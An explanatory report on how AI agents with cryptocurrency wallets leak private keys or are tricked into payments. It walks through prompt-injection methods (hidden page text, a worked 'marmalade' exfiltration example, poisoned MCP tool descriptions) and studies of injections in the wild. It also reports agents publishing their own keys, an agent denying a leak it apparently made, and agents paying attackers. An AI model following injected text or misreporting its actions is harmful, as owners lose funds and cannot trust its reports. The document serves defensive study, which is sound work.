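# How AI agents leak cryptocurrency private keys, and why the stolen funds are hard to recover

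## Private keys, AI agents and the places where a key can be read

A cryptocurrency is money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly without a bank. The ledger lists addresses and what each one holds. Every address has a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, and anyone who has the key can spend what the address holds. Developers now give these keys to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as running commands or sending payments. Many of these agents run on machines where the key is stored in a file the agent can open. The key can then leak through the agent's own posts, through a web page or tool output containing hidden instructions, through a service that relays the agent's traffic, or through a compromised software package.

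Funds stolen this way are hard to recover for two separate reasons. Bots called sweepers empty an address whose key is exposed, often before the owner notices, which leaves no time to move the funds to safety. And once a blockchain payment is final, no bank or card company can reverse it, regardless of how quickly the thief acted.

### What a signature proves

On Ethereum, whose account rules many other blockchains share, a private key is 32 random bytes, treated as a very large number $d$. Wallet software multiplies a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve by $d$ to get another point, the public key $Q = dG$. It then applies a hash function called Keccak-256 to $Q$ and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address. Any computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover $d$ from $Q$ in a useful amount of time.

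No registrar issues a private key. elizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto*, the wallet documentation of a framework for building agents, describes the whole procedure as getting 32 random bytes from the machine and doing the arithmetic locally. The lack of a registrar makes it easy to open an account, but it also means nobody can cancel the key later.

To spend, the wallet writes out a transaction (recipient, amount, a counter called the nonce, a few other fields) and hashes it to a number $h$. It picks a fresh random number $k$, computes the point $R = kG$, takes $r$ from the horizontal coordinate of $R$, and calculates

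$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the number of points that $G$ generates. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$ plus a small marker that settles which point $R$ was. A computer on the network that receives all this can work out

$$r^{-1}(sR - hG) = r^{-1}(h + rd - h)G = dG = Q.$$

The computer recovers the public key from the signature, hashes it to an address, and takes the money from that address. If somebody had altered the amount on the way, $h$ would be different, the calculation would produce an unrelated public key, and the network would try to take the money from an address that almost certainly holds nothing. The nonce prevents anyone from submitting the same signed payment twice.

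So a valid signature proves only that someone who knew $d$ approved this exact transaction. Ethereum's documentation page, *Ethereum accounts*, gives the example of Eve, who wants to broadcast a payment from Alice's account to herself. She needs Alice's key to produce a signature that leads back to Alice's address, but if she has the key, her signature is as valid as Alice's. The formula doesn't include the signer's name, device or intention, and the network makes no further check that could identify Eve as the signer.

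The owner of an ordinary Ethereum address cannot change its private key the way they could change a password. A company can replace a password in its database, lock the account or ask for a second proof of identity. An Ethereum address of this kind is computed from its key, so a new key means a new address, and the old key still works at the old one. An owner whose key has leaked can only move the funds to another address, using the same key that the thief now has.

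Contract accounts are an exception because they have no private key. Program code on the blockchain controls them, and that code can include a way to replace an authorised signer. A newer Ethereum feature, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary address use a contract's code, but the address's private key still works. Whoever holds that key can sign a new authorisation to change or remove the code.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls the private key a bearer asset and contrasts it with the API keys that programs use to reach web services. A service's operator can limit an API key to certain actions and revoke it, but a private key carries full authority for as long as the address exists. Leaking a seed phrase is worse, because a wallet derives all its private keys from that list of words (commonly 12 or 24). One leaked phrase can expose dozens of addresses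 on several blockchains.

### Why developers give agents wallets at all

Despite the risks, there are reasons to give a language model a private key. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that an agent can watch token prices, other people's wallets and social media continuously, and trade on what it finds faster than a person could. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of computer security survey) that blockchains are difficult to use, and that an agent can turn a plain request into a correctly formatted transaction. They distinguish agents that answer questions, agents that carry out explicit commands, and agents that pursue a goal such as higher returns over many steps. The first kind only needs to read the ledger. The other two must submit transactions, which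 *SoK* notes often requires access to users' private keys.

Small automatic purchases are a newer reason to give agents keys. Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentBank* that agents increasingly pay for data and computation from individually funded wallets, through protocols such as x402. Under x402, a web server answers a request with payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Owners don't want to approve each of these payments themselves.

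*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, is sceptical of the grander claims. It argues that a wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent, that an administrator can still shut down the model's server, and that programs could already use conventional financial services. The wallet does allow automation without a human approving each step. That seems right, but it also removes a safeguard, because a person approving each payment might notice a strange one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) goes further and calls the standard private-key model a poor fit for autonomous agents, which need delegated authority with limits rather than absolute control.

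### One trade, step by step

Where the key can leak depends on how an agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The growing text that the model reads each time is called its context.

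The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it runs the commands and signs the payments, so a wallet can work without the model seeing the key.

Suppose an owner sets up a trading agent and asks it to swap 1 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, for USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. elizaOS's *Overview* of its Ethereum plugin gives this kind of request as an example, and requires the owner to supply the private key as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a running program. Sample code from the exchange Coinbase for AgentKit, its toolkit for agents with wallets, reads the key the same way. Owners commonly keep these values in a .env file, a plain text file that the program loads when it starts. elizaOS recommends environment variables over writing the key into the code, which is sensible because people publish code, but a key in a .env file is still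 stored in plain text.

The agent starts, loads the file, and sends the model the owner's request, which doesn't contain the key. The model requests the wallet's balance and the current price, reads the results, and requests the swap. The wallet code then takes the key from the environment, signs the transaction and broadcasts it with the signature but without the key. The model gets back a transaction hash, which identifies the payment, and reports success. In this version, the key has been in two places, the disk and the memory of the running program.

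Suppose the swap fails with an unhelpful error. The model also has a general tool for running shell commands, so it investigates much as a human developer would, by printing the configuration file or listing the environment variables. The loop then adds the output, which contains the key, to the context. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire conversation with each request to the model. An agent built like that would transmit the key at every later step until the conversation ended or the program replaced the conversation with a shorter version. If the agent can also publish posts or upload code, it might include the key in them.

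| Place | How the key gets there | What can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | The owner or the framework saves it in a .env or configuration file | Programs running under the same user account; anyone with a copy of the folder |
| Process environment | The agent loads the file on starting | The agent's own code, and any command that inherits the variables |
| Model context | A user pastes it into a message, or a tool prints it | The model, which may repeat it in later output |
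| Logs | The agent records messages or tool outputs | People and services with access to the records |
| Network traffic | The agent sends its context to the model | The company running the model, and any router in between |
| Installed packages | The package's code runs on the same machine, or inside the agent | Whoever wrote or altered the package, if the code sends the key out |

Developers have put safeguards at most of these places, but each has limits. elizaOS saves keys in a configuration file that only the owner's user account may read. This keeps out other accounts on the machine, but a command launched by the agent normally runs under the owner's account and can therefore read the file. elizaOS also offers a function that masks all but the first and last four characters of secrets in logs, but it protects only the log lines that pass through it.

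Environment variables leave a similar gap. Commands generally inherit the variables of the program that launches them, and Anthropic documents this for its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter that Codex can use to withhold variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The filter would catch a variable named EVM_PRIVATE_KEY, but it would miss a seed phrase stored as MNEMONIC unless the owner added a rule. It also would not stop a command from opening the .env file.

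According to the same guide, Codex can keep a history file on disk, and an optional monitoring feature, off by default, exports records that include snippets of tool output. Another setting sends the agent's traffic through a router, a service that relays requests and responses between an agent and the company running the model. Encryption protects the text on its way to the router, but the router's operator can read it on arrival. OpenAI evidently saw the danger in this setting, because Codex ignores it in a project's own configuration file, which prevents a downloaded project from quietly redirecting the traffic.

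In its guide to agents, the blockchain Base tells users never to put a private key or seed phrase in a message to the agent, and to keep it in environment variables or secure configuration instead. This is good advice, but it prevents only one of the two ways a key can enter the model's context.

### Prompt injection

In the failed trade, the model searched for the key by accident. Someone else can also cause it to search through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the owner's request and a stranger's web page both end up as text in the same context. Developers can label each item with its source, and Bolin describes a scheme of roles that indicate how much weight a message should have. But how closely a model follows such labels depends on its training, and nothing in the loop itself stops a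 sentence in a tool output from influencing the next action.

A trading agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. The sources listed in *SoK*, a survey of agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), include market news, social media, messages from other agents, and blockchain data such as token names and transaction memos. Anyone can create a token and choose its name, so an agent that lists the tokens in its own wallet may be reading an attacker's words. The survey also describes attacks on an agent's long-term memory, where a planted entry can affect decisions in later sessions, even after the original page or message is gone.

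The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can read the .env file and send messages, the instruction can make it send the private key stored there to the attacker. If the agent can't read the file, the attacker may still be able to make it send a payment from the wallet.

### Packages and the moments at which their code runs

An attacker who gets code onto the machine doesn't need to persuade a model. Like nearly all modern software, agents consist largely of other people's packages. The packages a program installs and runs are called its dependencies. For example, elizaOS's Ethereum plugin uses a software kit from LiFi to find the best price for a swap. Any further packages that the kit brings in are transitive dependencies of the agent, which its owner never chose and may not know by name.

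A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on, such as packages of code. elizaOS is written in the JavaScript family of languages, whose developers mostly install packages with a tool called npm. A package can contain scripts labelled preinstall, install and postinstall. Until recently, npm ran these automatically during installation, before the owner had used the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reported that GitHub, which maintains npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" and said they also ran for every transitive dependency.

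A package can also run code while it is being built. Some packages include parts that the user's machine must compile, and npm would start compiling automatically if it found a particular file, even if the package listed no install script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) also describes a less obvious way to run code, in which a package fetched from a Git repository could substitute its own program for Git. This worked even when the user had told npm to ignore scripts.

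Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, reverses these defaults. Install scripts and automatic compilation now need explicit approval, as do packages from Git repositories and remote web addresses. This is a large change, but it covers only installation. When a program imports a package (loads it for use), the package's code runs with the program's own rights, and npm does not control it. Import may be more dangerous than installation for an agent's key, because the imported code often runs inside the process that has just loaded the key, while an install script has to search the disk and may not find it.

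### Stealing the key and misusing the agent

An attacker can also take an agent's money without learning its key. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent with its own funds, which signed a payment of about $100,000 in ETH to an attacker after a command injection. In another of their examples, an agent named Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, with no attacker involved.

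Mao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an attack "Prompt-to-Transaction" when injected text leads to an unauthorised payment, and "Prompt-to-Key" when it breaches the boundary around the key. They collected three works that directly support Prompt-to-Transaction but only one that supports Prompt-to-Key.

Some designs keep the key in a separate signer, so the agent can request payments without holding it. In one setup that Base documents, the .env file contains a credential for Coinbase's wallet service instead of the wallet's private key. This makes the key harder to steal. A hijacked agent can still misuse the wallet, but limits on what the signer approves can contain the damage. For instance, elizaOS's default signing policy requires human approval above 0.01 ETH and refuses more than 50 transactions a day, so a hijacked agent could send at most half an ETH a day in plain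 ETH transfers without approval. The policy doesn't apply to someone who has copied the key, because they can sign on another computer. Switching off a hijacked agent protects whatever is left in the wallet, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the key, so the owner has to move the remaining funds to a new address before the thief takes them.

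## An agent that published its own key: Owockibot

In early February 2026, an AI agent called Owockibot published the private key to its own wallet, and someone took about $2,100. Published accounts treat the leak as an accident, not the result of an attack on the agent.

The bot was a project of Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. Kryll's *Owockibot Audit Report*, a profile on a site that rates crypto tokens, describes it as an experiment in software that finds work, completes tasks and manages money without human intervention. Its main product was a bounty board, where people posted small jobs and AI agents claimed them for payment in USDC. The board handled more than 100 jobs, which paid about $56 on average, so the thief took roughly as much as 37 average jobs paid.

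For this work the bot had a hot wallet, one whose key is kept on an internet-connected computer. It also had internet access and, judging by where the key turned up, could publish to GitHub. The bot's software must also have been able to read the key. A separate signer would have prevented that.

The key appeared in several public places, including a GitHub repository (a project folder with its full history of changes). According to press accounts, the bot denied leaking it, and Owocki cut off the bot's internet access. He also halted its cryptocurrency operations to rebuild it with more attention to security. The price of the project's token crashed, so token holders lost money even if they had none in the stolen wallet.

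Owocki doesn't appear to have published a detailed post-mortem. It is unclear from press accounts where the key appeared first, how long it was public before the theft, or which copy the thief used. It is also unclear how the key got into the agent's output, and whether a message from a stranger played any part. Kryll mentions that the rebuild was meant to prevent "hallucinated" security flaws in wallets that agents manage. This may mean the agent wrote faulty code, but Kryll doesn't describe the flaw.

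The bot's denial is weak evidence that it didn't leak the key. A model answers from its training and the text in its context, and it has no separate memory of what the program around it did. If the agent published the key in an earlier conversation, or in a part of the current one that the program had since shortened, the model could deny the leak because its context held no record of it. An owner should check the logs and the published material instead of asking the agent.

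The project seems to have resumed within weeks. On March 2, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Owockibot creates always-on marketplace with Gitcoin-style coordination tools* (2026) described it as a market for agents' labour. Four days later, a GitHub account named owocki-bot proposed a new article for a Gitcoin repository (*Add research article*, 2026). But a person could be operating that account, and neither source shows whether the bot has a private key again.

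### How a key gets out without an attacker

The details of Owockibot's leak are missing, so the following example is made up. Suppose an agent keeps its wallet key in a .env file, and its owner asks it to publish its code so that other people can run their own bounty boards. To explain which settings the program requires, the agent opens the .env file, which brings the key into the model's context. The model then writes a sample configuration file and copies in the real key instead of a placeholder. Finally, the agent records the changes in a Git commit and uploads it to a public repository.

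Every step in this sequence is a normal part of the agent's job. The same mistake could also expose a key in a log attached to a bug report or in a post about how the agent works.

A wallet key is also hard to recognise. An Ethereum private key is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). A transaction hash has the same format, and an agent that pays people has good reason to publish transaction hashes as proof of payment. A filter that blocked every string in this format would block those hashes too. Many web services avoid the problem by starting their API keys with a fixed prefix that scanning software can look for.

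The agent can also publish a key that the model has never seen, most simply by uploading the whole project folder with the .env file inside. Developers guard against this with a .gitignore file, which lists files that Git should leave out, but this doesn't help if a program has copied the key into a log or backup that isn't on the list.

*Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, gives a less obvious example from a website the poster had built with an agent. The agent wrote a setting for Vite, a tool that packages a site's code for browsers. The setting made Vite copy the value of an environment variable, an API key for Google's Gemini models, into the public code. The model needed to know only the variable's name to write that line. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. The poster accepted responsibility for deploying the site but pointed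 out that non-technical users rely on the agent to catch such mistakes.

So keeping the key out of the model's context prevents only some of these leaks. If the agent writes and runs code on a machine where the key is readable, that code can still publish the key.

### Why deleting the post or commit is not enough

An owner who notices the leak will probably delete the file first, but Git keeps old versions, so the key stays in an earlier commit in the project's history. The owner can rewrite the history, but that doesn't change copies other people have already downloaded. Similarly, deleting a social media post doesn't remove screenshots or archived copies.

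Somebody may well have made a copy. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public GitHub commits as they appear and emails the people responsible for any leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) says the company sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. Thieves can run sweepers that watch the same commits.

The owner of a leaked API key should have the service cancel it, but owners often don't. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. No service can cancel an ordinary wallet key. A thief who finds an old one can compute its address, check the balance on the public ledger, and return if the owner sends money to that address again.

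Deleting the key from the owner's own machine is also difficult. GitGuardian analysed data that attackers had collected from 6,943 computers in a supply-chain attack called Shai-Hulud 2. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including configuration files, build outputs and tool caches. More than half of those computers were automated build servers, so the figure doesn't describe a typical laptop, but it suggests that cleaning one file will rarely be enough.

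People make this mistake too. Schneier's *South Korean Police Accidentally Post Cryptocurrency Wallet Password* covers a case in which South Korea's tax service, not the police, published a photo showing a wallet's seed phrase. Someone then took $4.4 million. One reader commented that the leaked keys would still work even if the owner changed the PIN on the wallet device or restored the same phrase on a new device.

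### Secrets in Moltbot workspaces

Owockibot was one bot with a small balance, but similar leaks occurred among many users of Moltbot. Moltbot is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can be operated through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and later OpenClaw (Fortune, 2026).

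The assistant keeps its memory and files in a folder called a workspace, which is set up as a Git repository so that users can back it up. The documentation tells users to keep the repository private, but some made it public. GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets*, from late January 2026, reported 181 different secrets leaked since November, of which 65 still worked. One gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a group of servers at a financial technology company.

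The design made such accidents likely. According to GitGuardian, the workspace collects session logs and tool outputs, which can include passwords that a user pasted into a chat. Uploading the folder therefore publishes these records along with the files the user meant to share. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* adds that Moltbot stored credentials and environment variables as plain text in a separate folder, and that credentials could remain in backup files after a user deleted them.

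GitGuardian got its count of 181 by searching for repositories with "clawdbot" or "moltbot" in their names. This search misses workspaces with other names and may include related projects that weren't workspaces. The company didn't report how many repositories it searched, so the count can't be turned into a rate. It also didn't separate secrets the agent wrote into a file from those the user put there. The examples GitGuardian gives are credentials for online services, not wallet keys.

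The count is also old. The project had about 85,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) when GitGuardian wrote about it. By August 26, it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

### How common leaked secrets are

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets across public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The count includes any credential that could give access to something, such as passwords, API keys and private keys of all kinds. The company doesn't give a separate figure for cryptocurrency wallets. Its software recognises some secrets by their format and classifies the rest with machine learning. The company reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the same method to make the years comparable. It also excluded repositories with abnormally high leak rates.

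The total is large partly because people published so much code. Public commits rose by about 43%, to 1.94 billion, while the number of secrets grew more slowly. There were roughly 16 secrets per 1,000 commits in 2024 and 15 in 2025, so the rate fell slightly in the year when AI coding tools spread most quickly. GitGuardian says a GitHub feature that blocks uploads containing recognised credentials helped limit leaks.

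AI did give people more credentials to leak. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, an increase of 81%. It also found 24,008 in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Official setup guides are partly to blame, because several told users to write the key directly into the file. An agent's owner could leak a credential this way before the agent did anything.

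### Whether the AI causes the leaks

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This figure drew the most attention, and SC Media's headline, *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), applied it to AI assistants in general.

The monthly figures are less alarming. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%), about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. These figures are inconsistent with the annual average of 3.2%, since no month exceeded 3.1%. GitGuardian must have measured the two differently, but it doesn't explain how. The rate probably was high and later fell, but the exact ratio is less reliable.

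Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. For much of the year its commits were about twice as long as human ones, and a longer commit has more room for a secret. That alone could account for most of the difference. The people using Claude Code may also have been less experienced, or building the kind of application that needs many API keys. And GitGuardian could identify a Claude Code commit only if the commit record named the tool as co-author, so some AI-written code must have been counted as human.

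The later fall is just as hard to interpret. GitGuardian links it to the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. That may be right, but the commits were also getting shorter relative to human ones. Their number also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most people using the tool at the end of the year had not used it at the start. A fairer test would give similar developers the same tasks, with and without the agent, and count the leaks.

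The comparison is also of little use for judging agents like Owockibot, because a person made each commit that GitGuardian compared and had a chance to look at it first. GitGuardian puts agents that commit under their own accounts in a separate category and published no leak rate for them.

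## Hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs

Owockibot seems to have leaked its key on its own. To steal a key using hidden instructions, an attacker needs an agent that reads text the attacker controls, can access the key, and can send data somewhere the attacker can see.

A developer could try this without risking any money. The developer would save a file containing the word "marmalade" where the wallet key would normally go, then publish a sourdough recipe on a personal website with a comment form below it. The page's code would include an instruction, not displayed by browsers, for AI assistants to copy the file's contents into the comment form. The developer would then ask the agent to summarise the recipe.

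The agent's browsing tool fetches the page and returns its text, including the hidden sentence. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it requests the file, and "marmalade" enters its context. It then submits the word through the form, and the developer finds it posted as a comment under the recipe. If the file had held a real key and a stranger had owned the website, the stranger could now use the key to empty the wallet.

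Removing any one of the conditions stops the attack. If the agent reads only pages that no stranger can edit, the hidden instruction never reaches the model. If the file is on a computer that the agent's tools can't access, the model has nothing to copy even if it follows the instruction. And if the agent can read the file but can't submit forms or contact outside addresses, anything the model copies goes no further than the agent's logs and the company running the model.

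A trading agent can hardly avoid reading text written by strangers. Blocking outgoing data is also hard, because a website's owner can see the URL of any page the agent requests from it, and a 64-character key easily fits in a URL. The most practical defense is probably to keep the key where the agent can't read it.

Stealing money through a payment depends on fewer conditions than stealing a key. The agent only has to read the attacker's text and be able to spend, because the payment itself sends the money to the attacker. Many published accounts of hidden instructions group leaked secrets and payments together, although losing the key is worse.

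### What researchers have found on web pages

Researchers call hidden instructions of this kind indirect prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Injections found through two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

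Only 13 of these injections were meant to extract data. Nine targeted the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted secrets. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Thousands more injections came from site owners who didn't want AI companies to copy personal information or copyrighted text.

Four in 15,387 is a minimum. The search could miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and the crawl leaves out most pages behind a login. A careful thief would also show the hidden text only to AI agents, and the crawl would miss it.

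Google scanned the same public archive, Common Crawl, and also found only a few attempts at data theft, none very sophisticated. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes one, an instruction to email a list of the computer's user accounts and everything in an SSH folder, where people normally keep login keys for other machines. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a very small base.

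In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten prompt injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One was hidden in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers don't display. It told AI assistants not to reveal "the flag" and to send "the secret API key". Sewani classes this as attempted API key theft. But players in hacking competitions also search for a "flag", so whoever wrote it may have been trying to thwart people who used AI to solve a puzzle.

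Two of the ten pages tried to get payments, one for $5,000 through PayPal and the other for a donation through the card processor Stripe. Another included a command that deletes files, in plain view. The other six tried to promote a site, steer an agent to an administrator's page, or spoil the AI's answer. Sewani concludes that criminals have weaponised the technique. That seems strong, because the collection also includes instructions to write "cows" repeatedly and to compose a poem about corn.

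Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases. Four contained instructions to make a payment. Three of these were for a subscription, a donation and a pair of running shoes, and the fourth was the same $5,000 PayPal transfer that Sewani found. Two cases contained commands to delete data, and one contained a request for sensitive information, apparently a company's contact details. None contained a request for a wallet key.

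The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection was a scam advertising "military glasses". Its author included 24 injections to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Some of the injected text had a font size of zero, some was transparent or white on white, and some lay far outside the visible area. The author also encoded instructions, repeated them in several languages, and used a script to assemble them after the page loaded, which would get past a scanner that checks only the original code.

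Most attackers don't go to this trouble. In Unit 42's wider data, 37.8% of injections were in plain visible text, often in places few people look, such as a footer. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of the injections they studied were invisible to visitors, but more than half of their sample came from HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. The two samples are too different to show how often attackers hide their text.

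Hiding an injection from people can also make it easier for a model to recognise. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text with all the page's code removed, 1.1% with the code left in, and 0.2% with the server's complete response. The code shows that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible box. If a tool strips the code first, the model loses that clue and the injection looks like an ordinary sentence. Part of the difference, though, arose because the longer formats exceeded what several models could read and produced errors in 20% to 26% of runs.

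### A request for 0.0012 ETH

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler, another security company, describes the clearest attempt to get cryptocurrency from an agent. Zscaler found fake documentation for a software package called requests-secure-v2. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that an agent trying to fix a coding problem would find it.

The attacker placed text outside the visible area telling the agent that it could resolve an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The attacker repeated the offer in metadata that search engines use to interpret a page, perhaps because some agents trust such data more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH to a fixed address, after which the page generated a fake API key. The low price helps the attacker because it falls below many spending limits. For example, elizaOS's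 default policy calls for approval above about eight times that amount.

Zscaler gave a test agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's address had received real payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested and may have come from an earlier scam, so they don't show that any agent fell for this one. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reported the campaign in July, but its headline fits the sandbox results better than the evidence from outside the sandbox.

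A second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the imitation as the authoritative DeBank site and instructed models to rank it first in answers to questions such as whether DeBank was safe. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. This attack can work even if the agent has no wallet, because the agent can send its owner to the fake site.

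| Source | What it examined | Attempts to get a secret | Attempts to get a payment | Commands to delete or damage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | 4, plus 9 for system prompts | No separate category | 157 injected commands, some of them destructive |
| Sewani | 10 pages | 1 (an API key) | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 42 | 12 cases | 1 (contact details) | 4 | 2 |
| Zscaler | 2 campaigns | None | 1 | None |

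Adding up the rows would count some attackers twice. The PayPal page is one overlap, and the running-shoe site in Unit 42's collection is another, because it belongs to the same group of sites as Zscaler's fake documentation.

None of the four sources identifies a victim, but the researchers may have missed some because they could see the pages and not the agents that visited them. Partly for this reason, Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted. It knew of no confirmed case in which the ad trick had got past a working ad checker. Agents have lost money to injected instructions, as AIxbt did, but the published evidence doesn't yet include a wallet key stolen through a public web page.

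### Poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned outputs

In the recipe example, the browsing tool returned the page unaltered, so the hidden sentence reached the model as tool output. A poisoned output can also come from a malicious tool, or from a router that alters the agent's traffic.

A tool's description can also contain malicious instructions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers tools to the agent. When the agent connects, the server sends each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. All of this goes into the model's context, so the model reads any malicious instructions before the user has asked for anything, and may follow them without calling the tool.

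Suppose the developer with the sourdough recipe installs a tool that converts grams to cups. A poisoned description could include a rule that the agent must open the marmalade file before saving any recipe. The agent might then open it with its ordinary file tool, and the log would show only trusted tools. A poisoned output would require the agent to run the converter, which would return an instruction along with the number of cups.

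The two attacks also require different access. To poison a description, the attacker usually has to either get the owner to install a malicious server or change one the owner already uses. Poisoning an output may only require editing something a legitimate tool will fetch, such as a product review or a token's name.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks hidden in tool descriptions in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools and added a tool with a poisoned description to the list the model saw. They then gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it called and with what inputs. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

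Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned rule and continued with the user's request.

The attacks in *MCPTox* that come closest to stealing a key tried to make the model read a private file. They succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the fake tool and 26.7% when the fake tool's rule applied to some other task. Attacks that changed an input, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%). A similar attack on a wallet agent would replace the address in a payment the owner had requested. The attacker wouldn't need the key, and the model would find the attack harder to notice because the owner did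 ask for a payment.

Wang and colleagues also put another team's tool-output attacks into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b, a small open model, with its reasoning mode on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. The researchers suggest that a bare command works in an output because the output is the newest thing in the context, while a command in a description has to specify when it applies and give a plausible reason. So a model's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

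*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds, along with attacks on the inputs. It contains 2,000 attacks of 12 types, built from 65 tasks and 405 tools, and runs the tools instead of simulating them. In the planning stage, a malicious tool might have a trusted tool's name or a description that calls it the best available. When the model calls a tool, the tool can request an unnecessary input, which gives the model a place to put private information. In the response stage, the output might be disguised as a message from the user, or as an error that the model can fix only by following instructions.

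The highest attack success rate against any model was 75.83%. Zhang and colleagues also scored how well the agents did their ordinary work under attack, since an agent that can't use tools would be very secure but useless. They found that stronger models were more vulnerable because they were better at using tools and following instructions. *MCPTox* reported a similar pattern, in which 14.0% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched off, about a third of the rate with reasoning on.

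### Tests from 2026

Those findings are old for this field, and later tests had more mixed results. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer directly to an agent in a browser. Poisoned tool descriptions made the three models tested call the malicious tool 78%, 38% and 62% of the time, an average of 59%. The agents still completed 81% of their tasks, so the owner would often have received the expected result and had little reason to suspect an attack.

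The paper concludes that the attack needs both a suitable tool name and a poisoned description, but its results don't quite support this. An injected description never worked when the tool's name was unlike that of any expected tool, but a plausible business-sounding name worked 39% of the time without an injected description. A scanner that looked for suspicious commands in descriptions would miss the attack in that case.

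The broadest recent test, from November, is *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). It combined 18 models with 12 frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli checked whether secrets had actually left the machine by setting up a server to receive them, whereas *MCPTox* had counted only what the model tried to do.

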